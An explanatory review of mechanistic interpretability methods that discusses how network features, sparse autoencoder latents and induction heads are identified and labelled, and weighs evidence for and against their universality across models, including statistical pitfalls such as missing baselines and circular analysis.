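# Checking the names given to neural network features and circuits, and testing whether they recur across models

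## How parts of a neural network are found, named and compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Nobody designs these parts. They form during training, which adjusts the network's weights, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs fit the data. Researchers then name the parts for what they appear to do, such as a "curve detector" that responds to curved edges in pictures or an "induction head" that continues repeated sequences. Researchers who study other models look for the same parts and often report finding them. The accuracy of these reports matters because, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) point out in *A Toy Model of Universality*, lessons from small networks will carry over to the large ones people use if different models learn similar parts. Otherwise,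 the field needs automated tools that can interpret each model of interest directly.

### The parts

The smallest unit of a network is the neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs one number. That number is the neuron's activation on the given input, and the output of any larger component is also called its activation. Most of the models discussed here are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Transformers alternate between two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. At each position, a head gives the tokens up to that point weights that sum to one, and researchers say that it "attends to" the tokens with large weights. The MLPs, which contain the neurons, then transform the information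 at each position separately. Heads and MLPs both add their results to a running list of numbers for that position, called the residual stream, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Single neurons are hard to name because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore also look at directions. If a layer has 512 neurons, their activations on an input are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. A single neuron is a direction along one axis. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a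 neuron or a direction. Barez and colleagues use the word only if the activation predicts the presence of a concept and changing the activation changes behaviour related to that concept.

To find useful directions, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum over a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

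Here b is a constant and each fᵢ(x) is the strength of one dictionary entry, called a latent, on that input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the latents, so that only a few are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons, because they hypothesised that the network represents more features in the layer than the layer has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Many papers also call latents "features", which blurs the distinction between something the SAE produced and a property that the network may or may not represent.

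A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular computation. The seed is the random starting point of a training run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Two runs that differ only in their seed are about as similar as two separately trained models can be, but researchers still don't know in advance which components correspond. Trott notes that the position of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so the first head of layer three need not do the same job in both runs. To compare the two models, researchers have to search for the matching head.

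### From a component to a label

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of interpreting a network into three steps: breaking it into components, describing what each one does, and checking the description. A latent that Bricken and colleagues studied in a one-layer transformer illustrates these steps.

Bricken and colleagues began with the texts on which the latent was most active. These were in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which suggested the label "Arabic script". The strongest examples can mislead, since a component may respond to one thing at full strength and to something else at lower levels, so the label needs a test on ordinary text across the whole range of activation. Because Arabic script is easy to detect from character codes, they could score every token automatically. Arabic-script tokens make up 0.13% of the training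 data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, roughly six hundred times their share of the data. That 81% rises to 98% where the activation exceeds 5 and falls to 25% where the latent is barely active.

Those percentages measure specificity, which is how often the script is present when the latent is on. Sensitivity, which is how often the latent is on when the script is present, was lower. The latent missed several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired. The correlation between the latent's activity and the presence of Arabic script, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity, was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. "Arabic script" is therefore a good label for this latent, though the model uses several latents to represent the script.

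The evidence so far concerns only inputs. An SAE is trained only on activations, so a latent could reflect a pattern in the text that the network never uses. To rule this out, researchers intervene on the network, for example by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and observing what changes. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and judged the resulting text to be consistent with the label.

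Ablation resembles knocking out a gene, and its results need the same care in interpretation. A researcher can set a head's output to zero and either let everything downstream change or freeze the attention patterns of later heads so that only part of the effect gets through. These two procedures measure different things. A null result is also ambiguous, because other pathways can compensate for the loss and leave behaviour unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper on false findings in the field, first posted in 2025, lists cases where this happened.

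Large SAEs have millions of latents, too many to examine by hand, so a second language model usually writes the labels. Researchers score each label by how well it predicts the latent's activity on further text. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, observe that these labels are based only on activations and carry no information about how the latent influences the output. Under the standard they adopt, which is close to that of Barez and colleagues, a latent must respond reliably to the concept, and changing the latent must alter the concept's role in the model's output.

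The last stage is to look for the component in another model. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data with a different seed and fitted a separate SAE to it. They then computed the correlation between the Arabic latent and each latent in the second SAE over about 41 million tokens. The highest correlation was 0.91. The best-matching latent also responded to Arabic script, and ablating it had similar effects. The two latents' influences on next-token predictions across the vocabulary were less strongly correlated. Bricken and colleagues say they chose this latent and the others they examined closely because these were easy to analyse, so the 0.91 figure does not describe a typical latent.

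Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between finding the roles of given components and finding components for given roles. Researchers studying the original model start from a component and look for its role, so they can be surprised by what it does. In the second model, they start from the role and score components for their resemblance to the one already described. This template search finds only better or worse matches, so it misses components that do something nobody has yet described.

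### The induction head

The most familiar template in language models is the induction head. When a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the model's probability that B comes next. If "Ada Lovelace" appears at the top of a page, the head makes "Lovelace" a more likely prediction the next time "Ada" occurs. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occur in the training data. It requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, and the induction head uses that information to find the position where the previous token was A. Transformers with a single layer therefore do not form induction heads, according to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022).

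Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of tokens, chosen at random so that a head cannot score well by exploiting the ordinary statistics of language. The definition has two parts. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. In copying, the head's output raises the logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) of the token it attends to.

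The score for prefix matching is simple to compute. Take L random tokens and repeat them once. Write A(i, j) for the attention that a head pays from position i to position j. The earlier copy of the token at position i lies at i − L, and the token after it at i − L + 1, so that

prefix-matching score = the average of A(i, i − L + 1) over all positions i in the second copy.

A head that always attended to exactly the right place would score 1, the value that *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) assigns to an ideal induction head. Published versions of the test use more repeats. Olsson and colleagues show a sequence of 25 tokens four times. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes the same test with 50 tokens shown four times, averaged over five sequences. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from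 Meta, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. Trott uses a similar score, the average of A(i, i − 1), for the simpler "1-back" head, which attends to the token just before the current one.

The scores form a continuum, so researchers have to choose the score above which a head counts as an induction head. A head can also have the right attention pattern without being an induction head. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. These heads attend to the right token and then lower its probability, so they don't meet the two-part definition. A search by attention pattern alone would still count them. The 2024 work on Llama-3-8B relies on prefix matching alone, on the ground that high scores specifically indicate induction heads. Trott, discussing his own measure,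 treats the right attention pattern as a necessary but not sufficient condition for the function.

### What it means to say that another model has the same part

Universality is the claim that the same features or circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues gave the hypothesis its usual form in 2020, for image models. Later authors divided it into a strong and a weak version, which Chughtai and colleagues define most clearly. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that common principles govern the solutions to a task, but each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

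Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on composition in finite groups. One of these groups consists of the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings, the network had to produce the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. They analysed the trained networks and found that they convert each reordering into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and read off the answer from the product. Each group has several basic families of matrices, known as its irreducible representations, and a network can use any selection of them. The network they analysed most closely used two of the six non-trivial families, which it learned at very different stages of training. The algorithm was the same across architectures and groups, but which families a network used, how many, and in what order it learned them varied with the seed and the training settings. This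 is good evidence for weak universality and against the strong form, at least in toy networks whose task has an exact mathematical solution.

Papers define weak and strong universality differently. Barez and colleagues use the weak form to mean that models converge on algorithms, and the strong form to mean that they converge on internal representations, for which they find less support. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review that later papers often cite on this point, defines the weak form so that specific features and circuits can vary between models. Ronge and colleagues cite that review for a weak form in which models with similar tasks, data and architecture end up with similar features. On this basis, they treat results from Llama 3.1 as indicative for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, whose internals they could not examine. The review's wording does not support this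 inference for any particular feature. Claims of universality are safer when they name the level at which two models are supposed to agree. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) separates four levels: the same input–output behaviour, the same steps of computation, the same information in the representations, and the same specialised components. Agreement at any of these levels is usually a matter of degree.

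Even with the level fixed, a sentence such as "model B also has induction heads" combines claims that need separate evidence. The description must have been correct in model A, where the name originated. A label based only on the strongest examples may be too narrow or wrong, and a search that starts from it will repeat the mistake in every model where it finds a match. Some component in model B must also fit the whole description. Heads that match prefixes but suppress the token they find meet only the prefix-matching half of the definition, which is the only half an attention score can check.

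Naming part of a network also implies that the name fits better than it would by chance or because of the search method alone. Checking this requires a null baseline, which is the score a method gives when what it claims to detect is absent. The best-known example comes from neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the fish's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. It tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about one test in twenty succeeds by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the measurements taken from this untrained network had a statistically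 significant correlation with whether the review was positive.

Correcting for the number of tests removes that error. Other cases are harder because the effect is well above chance but no larger than in a network with random weights. Such a network still passes on information about its input words, and a flexible enough method can detect it, so the choice of baseline matters. In the 50-token test on Llama-3-8B, a head that spread its attention evenly over the text would score about 0.02, and a score of 0.3 is well above that. A stricter baseline would be the highest score of any head in a one-layer transformer, which cannot form induction heads. For the Arabic latent, chance is very unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.91 over 41 million tokens. But both SAEs had the same design, both transformers had the same training data, and Arabic script stands out in that data whatever a transformer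 does with it. Repeating the search on a transformer with random weights would show how much of the match comes from the text and the SAE.

Researchers draw three different conclusions from this evidence. Some hold that networks share many of their parts and that earlier findings are a fair guide to new models. The strongest version of this view, which *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes and disputes, is that artificial networks and brains all converge on the same representations. Others hold that the methods produce much of the reported sharing, since they can return plausible findings even from networks that have learned nothing. Still others think the answer depends on the level of description. In Trott's comparison of 1-back heads across seeds, for example, the heads formed at nearly the same point in training, but their positions in the network varied considerably.

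## The case that networks learn the same parts and earlier findings are a fair guide

Networks that start from different random weights often become almost equally accurate, which led researchers to ask whether they also end up alike inside. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture but different random seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each network classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. Li and colleagues recorded every unit's activation on those images, then correlated each unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another.

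Li and colleagues first tried to pair each unit in one network with a unit in another. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, before falling to 75% in the fifth. Exclusive pairing, in which no two units may share a partner, often gave much worse matches for the units that were already hard to match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same thing. If one network uses six units for faces and another uses five, one of the six has to pair with something almost unrelated.

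An unmatched unit might carry something that the other network lacks, or the other network might divide the same information differently among its units. To find out which, Li and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicted each unit from the units of the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. About five units were enough to predict a unit in the first layer, and two or three in the second. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not know why. They also clustered units from both networks together, which allowed several units in one to match several in the other. In the first layer, this produced small groups that contained, for example, four units from each network, and the two sets of units spanned similar subspaces (a subspace is the set of all mixtures of a few directions). They concluded that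 the networks shared these subspaces but not the individual units within them, and that each network also had some features of its own. For networks that differ only in their seeds, this is good evidence of sharing in the early layers and weak evidence in the middle ones.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) supports the universality claim by showing curve detectors in four image classifiers of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also shows high-low frequency detectors in all four. These respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth variation on the other, a pattern that occurs where an object stands against a blurred background. The researchers had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in models trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet.

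Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal" and the claim speculative. They recognised that correlated activations would not be enough to establish it, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs. They thought a proper test would require characterising several features closely, showing that those features and not merely correlated ones form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. They suspected that universality was true but did not know whether it held beyond low-level vision. If it did, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for each new model. If not, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

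The high-low frequency detectors are the better evidence of the two, because nobody was looking for them. A follow-up article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, reports fifteen such neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 and describes them as a feature its authors would not have expected to find. The researchers' expectations therefore cannot explain the original discovery, but they could have influenced the sightings in later models, because by then they knew what to look for.

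### Counting universal neurons in GPT-2

One way to avoid this problem is to measure recurrence first and name the components afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using replications of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They used five small and five medium models, with only the random seed differing within each size. They chose such similar models because recurrence should be most likely among them, which would make the result a rough upper bound for models that differ more.

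They ran 100 million tokens of text through each model and recorded the activations of every neuron. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. The best of tens of thousands of candidates will always look fairly good, so they needed a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the layer and replaces its neurons with random mixtures of them. They then looked for the best match among these mixtures and subtracted it:

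excess correlation = the average, over the four other models, of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a rotated neuron)

Suppose a neuron's best matches in models trained from other seeds correlate with it at 0.8 on average, and the best random mixtures of those models' neurons correlate with it at 0.25. Its excess correlation is then 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no principle determines this threshold. The random mixtures come from rotating a layer, which preserves its information, so the comparison tests only whether single neurons match across seeds better than arbitrary directions do. A neuron can fail this test even if the other models represent the same property along a direction that mixes several neurons.

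In one medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, which is from a different model family, and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Neurons that matched well in one model generally matched well in all of them. The best and worst of a neuron's four matches differed by 0.05 on average. The matching neurons also tended to be at the same depth.

The universal neurons were unusual in other ways. They had large weights, and they were usually inactive but occasionally responded very strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single thing. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand, wrote several hundred automatic tests based on spelling, vocabulary and grammar, and sorted the neurons into families. The most common family responds to one particular word or part of a word. This family includes "alphabet neurons", which respond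 most to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as negation and plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada.

Gurnee and colleagues found the previous-token family after noticing one neuron that responded when the preceding token contained a comma. This led them to shift the labels in their tests by one token, and they found many more neurons that respond to the previous token. The search could not have created the neurons' recurrence across models, because they had measured it before they knew of the family. But they sorted only neurons that had passed the universality threshold, so it is unclear how many of the other 99% they would also have named.

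The great majority of neurons failed, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to catalogue networks neuron by neuron. Gurnee and colleagues took this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most network behaviour, and other researchers match SAE latents instead. Gurnee and colleagues did find some broader regularities in how neurons affect the output. From about halfway through the medium GPT-2s, more and more neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years. Near the end, the balance shifts suddenly towards neurons that lower the probability of such sets. This pattern was much the same in all five seeds.

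Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) later objected to the comparison between model sizes in *From Plato to Aristotle*, a paper mainly about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable networks converge on a common representation. They prove that subtracting a baseline can reverse the order of two scores if the baseline grows fast enough from one to the other, and they apply this to GPT-2. The best match among rotated neurons may rise with model size faster than the best match among real ones. The medium model would then have a smaller share of universal neurons because more was subtracted, even if its neurons matched as well as those of the small model. Shi and colleagues do not show that this happened. They propose holding the baseline fixed across sizes, which would distinguish this effect from a real drop in matching.

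If they are right, the count for the medium model is too low. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the evidence that some neurons recur, but it does weaken any claim that universality declines as models grow, which Gurnee and colleagues offered only as a possibility. Pythia-160M is hard to explain on either account, because it is much closer in size to the small GPT-2 than to the medium one, yet its share of universal neurons matches the medium one's.

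### Scoring dimensions before naming them

Studies of vision models have taken the same approach with units larger than a neuron. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) used principal components, which are perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in a layer's activations as possible. They scored each component by using linear regression to predict its activation on new photographs from the activations of other networks, then averaging the accuracy over those networks. A score near 1 means the component can be recovered from the activations of all the other networks by a linear mapping. They scored more than 200,000 components in networks that differed in seed, architecture or training task.

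Most components scored near zero, so they were specific to one network. A small subset scored very high in every comparison, in deep layers as well as early ones. Chen and Bonner also tried to predict each component from brain scans of eight people looking at 872 photographs. The scans best predicted the components that other networks shared. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal components made little difference to its measured similarity to the human brain.

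Twenty networks with random weights, analyzed in the same way, also had components in common, some of them present in every network, because photographs have regularities that survive random filtering. A high universality score alone therefore doesn't show that networks have learned the same thing. The shared components of untrained networks resembled brain activity much less than those of trained networks did, so the brain data distinguished the two cases.

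Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined what the shared dimensions contain. They showed 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models and measured how similarly each model represented every pair of photographs. They then broke each model's similarities into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. The weights refer to the same photographs in every model, so the dimensions can be compared directly. For each pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one, averaged the agreement, and corrected for chance by shuffling one model's photographs. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, with untrained networks near the bottom. The realistic maximum is about 0.84, the typical agreement between repeated decompositions of the same model.

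People looked at the dimensions only after this. Volunteers recruited online saw the 64 photographs with the largest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions, and judged whether these shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. The raters saw nothing in common for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. They found a shared concept for 80% of the most universal. Since the raters judged dimensions from the whole range of scores, this is much better evidence of a link between universality and interpretability than the families of GPT-2 neurons, though it still relies only on the strongest examples for each dimension.

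Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects (r = 0.74 across models), and human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out (r = 0.76). When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half, the more universal half predicted both better. For the human judgments the gap was modest, at 42% correct against 37%, where guessing gives 33%. The researchers suggest that models and brains converge because the same visual world shapes both.

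A model's architecture, size and accuracy had no reliable effect on universality, but its training task and data mattered in some comparisons. Models trained on single tasks such as removing noise or estimating depth scored low, and a model trained only on faces scored about half as high as otherwise identical models trained on varied objects. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their 162 models lean towards tasks that people find useful and that their photographs show everyday objects. Some of the agreement with human judgment may come from those choices. They also found that the dimensions specific to one model contribute as much to its similarity structure as the universal ones, so a catalogue of universal dimensions would leave out a large part of what each model represents.

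*Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports a similar link for single neurons. The paper compares each neuron's automatic interpretability score with its highest correlation with any neuron in another system. More interpretable neurons had better matches in all twelve comparisons among four vision models. The relationship was weaker in three small language models, which were given only isolated words. It also held between two macaques, with 58 and 110 recorded neurons. This supports using earlier findings as a guide, because researchers publish the components they can interpret, and those seem to be the ones most likely to recur.

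### What an earlier finding predicts

To serve as a guide, an earlier finding must yield a prediction that could fail, but not every part has to recur. Biologists reason this way from homology, the similarity between structures that species inherit from a common ancestor. An anatomist who knows the human arm expects a bat's wing to have one long bone nearest the body and two beyond it, and dissection could prove this wrong.

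Separately trained networks have similar data, tasks and architectures but no common ancestor, so their resemblance is closer to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar solutions. Trott notes that evolved systems often perform the same function in different ways, so a match in function doesn't imply a match in mechanism. Predictions about what a component does should therefore carry over to other networks more reliably than predictions about where it sits or how its weights produce the effect. Barez and colleagues warn that if only algorithms recur, detailed findings may hold only within one model family or task, and even a complete understanding of one model may not extend to another.

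Within those limits, a known mechanism is useful because it gives researchers several predictions to test. If a head in a new model is an induction head, it should match prefixes, copy tokens, and depend on a head in an earlier layer. Searching for the attention pattern will find candidates, and testing the other predictions can rule them out, as happened with heads that match prefixes but suppress the token they find. Trott would also check when in training the component forms. He argues that two circuits are more plausibly the same if they do the same job and also develop along similar lines.

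Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the pattern in the later layers of GPT-2. They worried that the pattern came from a quirk of GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, so they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on that quirk.

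The argument holds only if the test of a component is independent of the search that found it. If a researcher picks the head with the highest prefix-matching score in a new model, that score can't also serve as proof that it is an induction head, because some head would rank highest even if the model had no induction heads. The researcher needs evidence that the selection did not guarantee, such as a different measurement with a threshold set in advance.

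A test can be partly independent of the evidence that prompted it. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer of a medium GPT-2 with very large output weights but almost no direct effect on the scores of individual tokens. They guessed that it controls the model's confidence through the final normalisation step, which rescales the whole residual stream before the model scores the next token. When they fixed the neuron at higher values, the predictions became more uncertain, far more so than with twenty randomly chosen neurons. They found an even clearer pair of such neurons, with opposite effects, in a small GPT-2. The intervention tested something different from the original measurement, but the way the neuron was selected made a big effect likely, because large weights that barely affect the token scores tend to change the rescaling whatever the neuron is for. The experiment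 did not settle whether the model uses the neuron to express uncertainty, and in some cases raising its activation made the model more certain.

Olah and colleagues proposed a more demanding test in 2020. They wrote that it would be very strong evidence for universality if artificial networks predicted an unknown feature that biologists then found in animals, and that some neuroscientists had told them high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described neurons in mice that respond to a fine texture in one part of their visual field and a fixed coarse pattern in the other. The team found them by generating varied images that strongly excite a given neuron and checking the results in live animals, a method that could have turned up many other patterns. The resemblance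 to high-low frequency detectors is striking but not exact, since the mouse neurons tolerate shifts in the fine texture but not in the coarse pattern. The two groups also knew of each other's work, as Sophia Sanborn, whom Olah and colleagues thank for discussing links to neuroscience, co-wrote the mouse study. The result would be stronger evidence if someone had written down beforehand which pattern to expect and how close a match would have to be.

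## The case that looking for earlier findings inflates universality

Olah and colleagues already knew what high-low frequency detectors looked like when they searched for them in other image models. Searching for a known feature can inflate reported recurrence in four ways. A researcher may search so many components that one fits the description by chance. She may settle ambiguous evidence in favour of the familiar name. The label may be so broad that it fits components that do different things. Journals and authors may publish matches more readily than failures to match. The calculations below show how large each effect could be, using illustrative inputs because nobody has measured the actual rates.

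### Searching many components

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Suppose it has no head of the kind a researcher is looking for, but each head has a 1% chance of passing her test anyway. If the heads pass or fail independently, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.76

so a model without the head would seem to have it about three times in four. With a thousand heads, a false match is almost certain. To keep the risk at 5% for 144 heads, the test could wrongly pass only about one head in 2,800.

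Some findings are far too strong to be luck. For example, the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B are very close to the ideal value. The risk of a chance match is greater with lenient thresholds, and greater still when someone has no score and looks through attention patterns until one seems right.

Brain imaging has the same problem on a larger scale. A typical analysis tests each of 130,000 small volumes, called voxels. At a threshold of 0.001, pure noise would produce about 130 false hits. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon, using that threshold and ignoring clusters of fewer than three voxels. They still found one active cluster in the fish's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. Both disappeared under two standard corrections for multiple tests, even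 when the researchers relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%. Later retellings suggest that the active voxels distinguished one emotion from another, but the study only compared periods when photographs were on the screen with periods of rest. Every major software package already included the corrections, but only 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one.

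*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this to language models by testing a randomly weighted BERT on film reviews. Its authors deliberately left out the correction and did not expect the significant correlations to survive it.

Their later experiments address a problem that correction does not solve. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a layer's activations, on BERT and on 100 copies of it with freshly randomised weights. If k of the 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, then

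p = (1 + k) / (100 + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely match the trained one. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. The test can also confirm that a network has learned something. The final layers of Pythia-160M predicted the locations of named places clearly better than copies that kept the trained word embeddings (the input vectors for each token) but had random weights everywhere else.

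A researcher who probed two trained models for sentiment, and compared them only with guessing, would conclude that both represent it, but she could have concluded the same about two untrained networks. This does not mean that the trained layers lack the information. For parts of speech, the authors point out that much of the information is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Other methods, including SAEs, have similar trouble with random networks.

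### Choosing and measuring with the same data

Correcting for the number of tests does not remove another error, which Bennett and colleagues treat separately. Researchers make this error when they use the same data to choose what to study and to measure what they have chosen. In 2009 Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* and showed how much it can distort results.

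Researchers took brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scans, they selected the voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. They split the scans into halves for training and testing a classifier only after this selection. The classifier identified both the category of the object and which judgement the person was making with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers.

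The researchers had split the data only after choosing the voxels. The chosen voxels were those that happened to behave consistently across both halves, so the test half was no longer independent. When the researchers corrected the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, so that finding was a product of double dipping. Double dipping had also inflated accuracy for the object's category, which fell to about 75% but remained significant.

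It can also distort a description of something real. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located it with a properly corrected search for voxels more active in A than in D. The region they found appeared significantly more active in A than in B in 20 of 100 simulations, but a valid test would give that result in about 5. The search tended to select voxels in which noise raised the signal in A.

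A template search can go wrong in the same way. Even if the best-fitting head is genuine, noise will exaggerate its fit on the prompts the researcher used to choose it. Heads chosen this way from several models will therefore look more alike than they are.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong, because a paper's argument may not depend on the affected result and the distortion may be small.

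Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a kind of circularity closer to the one that worries critics of universality. Researchers inadvertently present existing knowledge as new discovery because they don't test the new hypothesis against what the field already knows. He estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade. The equivalent in interpretability would be to announce that two models share a component when their common data and architecture would produce the same score anyway.

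### Ambiguous evidence and familiar names

Suppose researchers look for a known component in 100 models. The evidence clearly supports the name in 30 models, clearly rules it out in 40, and is ambiguous in 30. If half of the ambiguous models really have the component, the true rate is 45%. Researchers who give all the ambiguous cases the familiar name will report 60%.

Someone who knows that induction heads have turned up in many transformers has good reason to expect them in the next one, and she may reasonably choose the familiar name when the evidence is unclear. But it is a mistake for someone else to treat her report as independent evidence that induction heads are universal, because that counts the earlier findings twice.

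An intervention can work perfectly and still give ambiguous evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network receives an input X, which is either 0 or 1, and copies it into two internal parts, A and B. It outputs 1 if either part is 1, so its output always equals X. The usual test of a proposed circuit is to set everything outside it to zero and check whether the output is still correct. Either part passes this test on its own, and neither is a simpler circuit than the other.

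A researcher who has read that an earlier model works through A will test A, get a perfect score, and report that the mechanism recurs, even though B would have got the same score. If she then forced A to 1 while X is 0, the network would output 1, but a circuit consisting only of B would output 0. Forcing B to 1 would rule out a circuit consisting only of A in the same way, leaving only the circuit that contains both. In a real network, it is hard to know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

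For this reason the paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they are willing to consider, and how they measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over those questions, of the difference between the network's answer and e's answer

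If several explanations share the lowest error, researchers should report them all, along with the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Under the proposal, researchers could still consider only a few explanations or, at the extreme, just one, as in a template search, but readers would then know that the list of candidates is an assumption and not a finding.

Researchers have also explained real networks in conflicting ways. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes one case. Chughtai and colleagues had explained how small networks compose group elements, and in 2024 another peer-reviewed paper contradicted their explanation. A third paper then found that both were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. The second team did not simply accept the earlier explanation, so this case does not show bias.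 But for a time the published evidence supported two incompatible explanations, and a researcher who knew only one of them could have gone on to find it in other networks.

### Broad labels

A label can also be accurate for two components that have little in common. Suppose a label covers five distinct behaviours, and each model has a component with one of the five, chosen at random. Two models will then share the exact behaviour 20% of the time, but the label will fit both components every time. Defining "induction head" by attention pattern alone would make the label too broad in this way.

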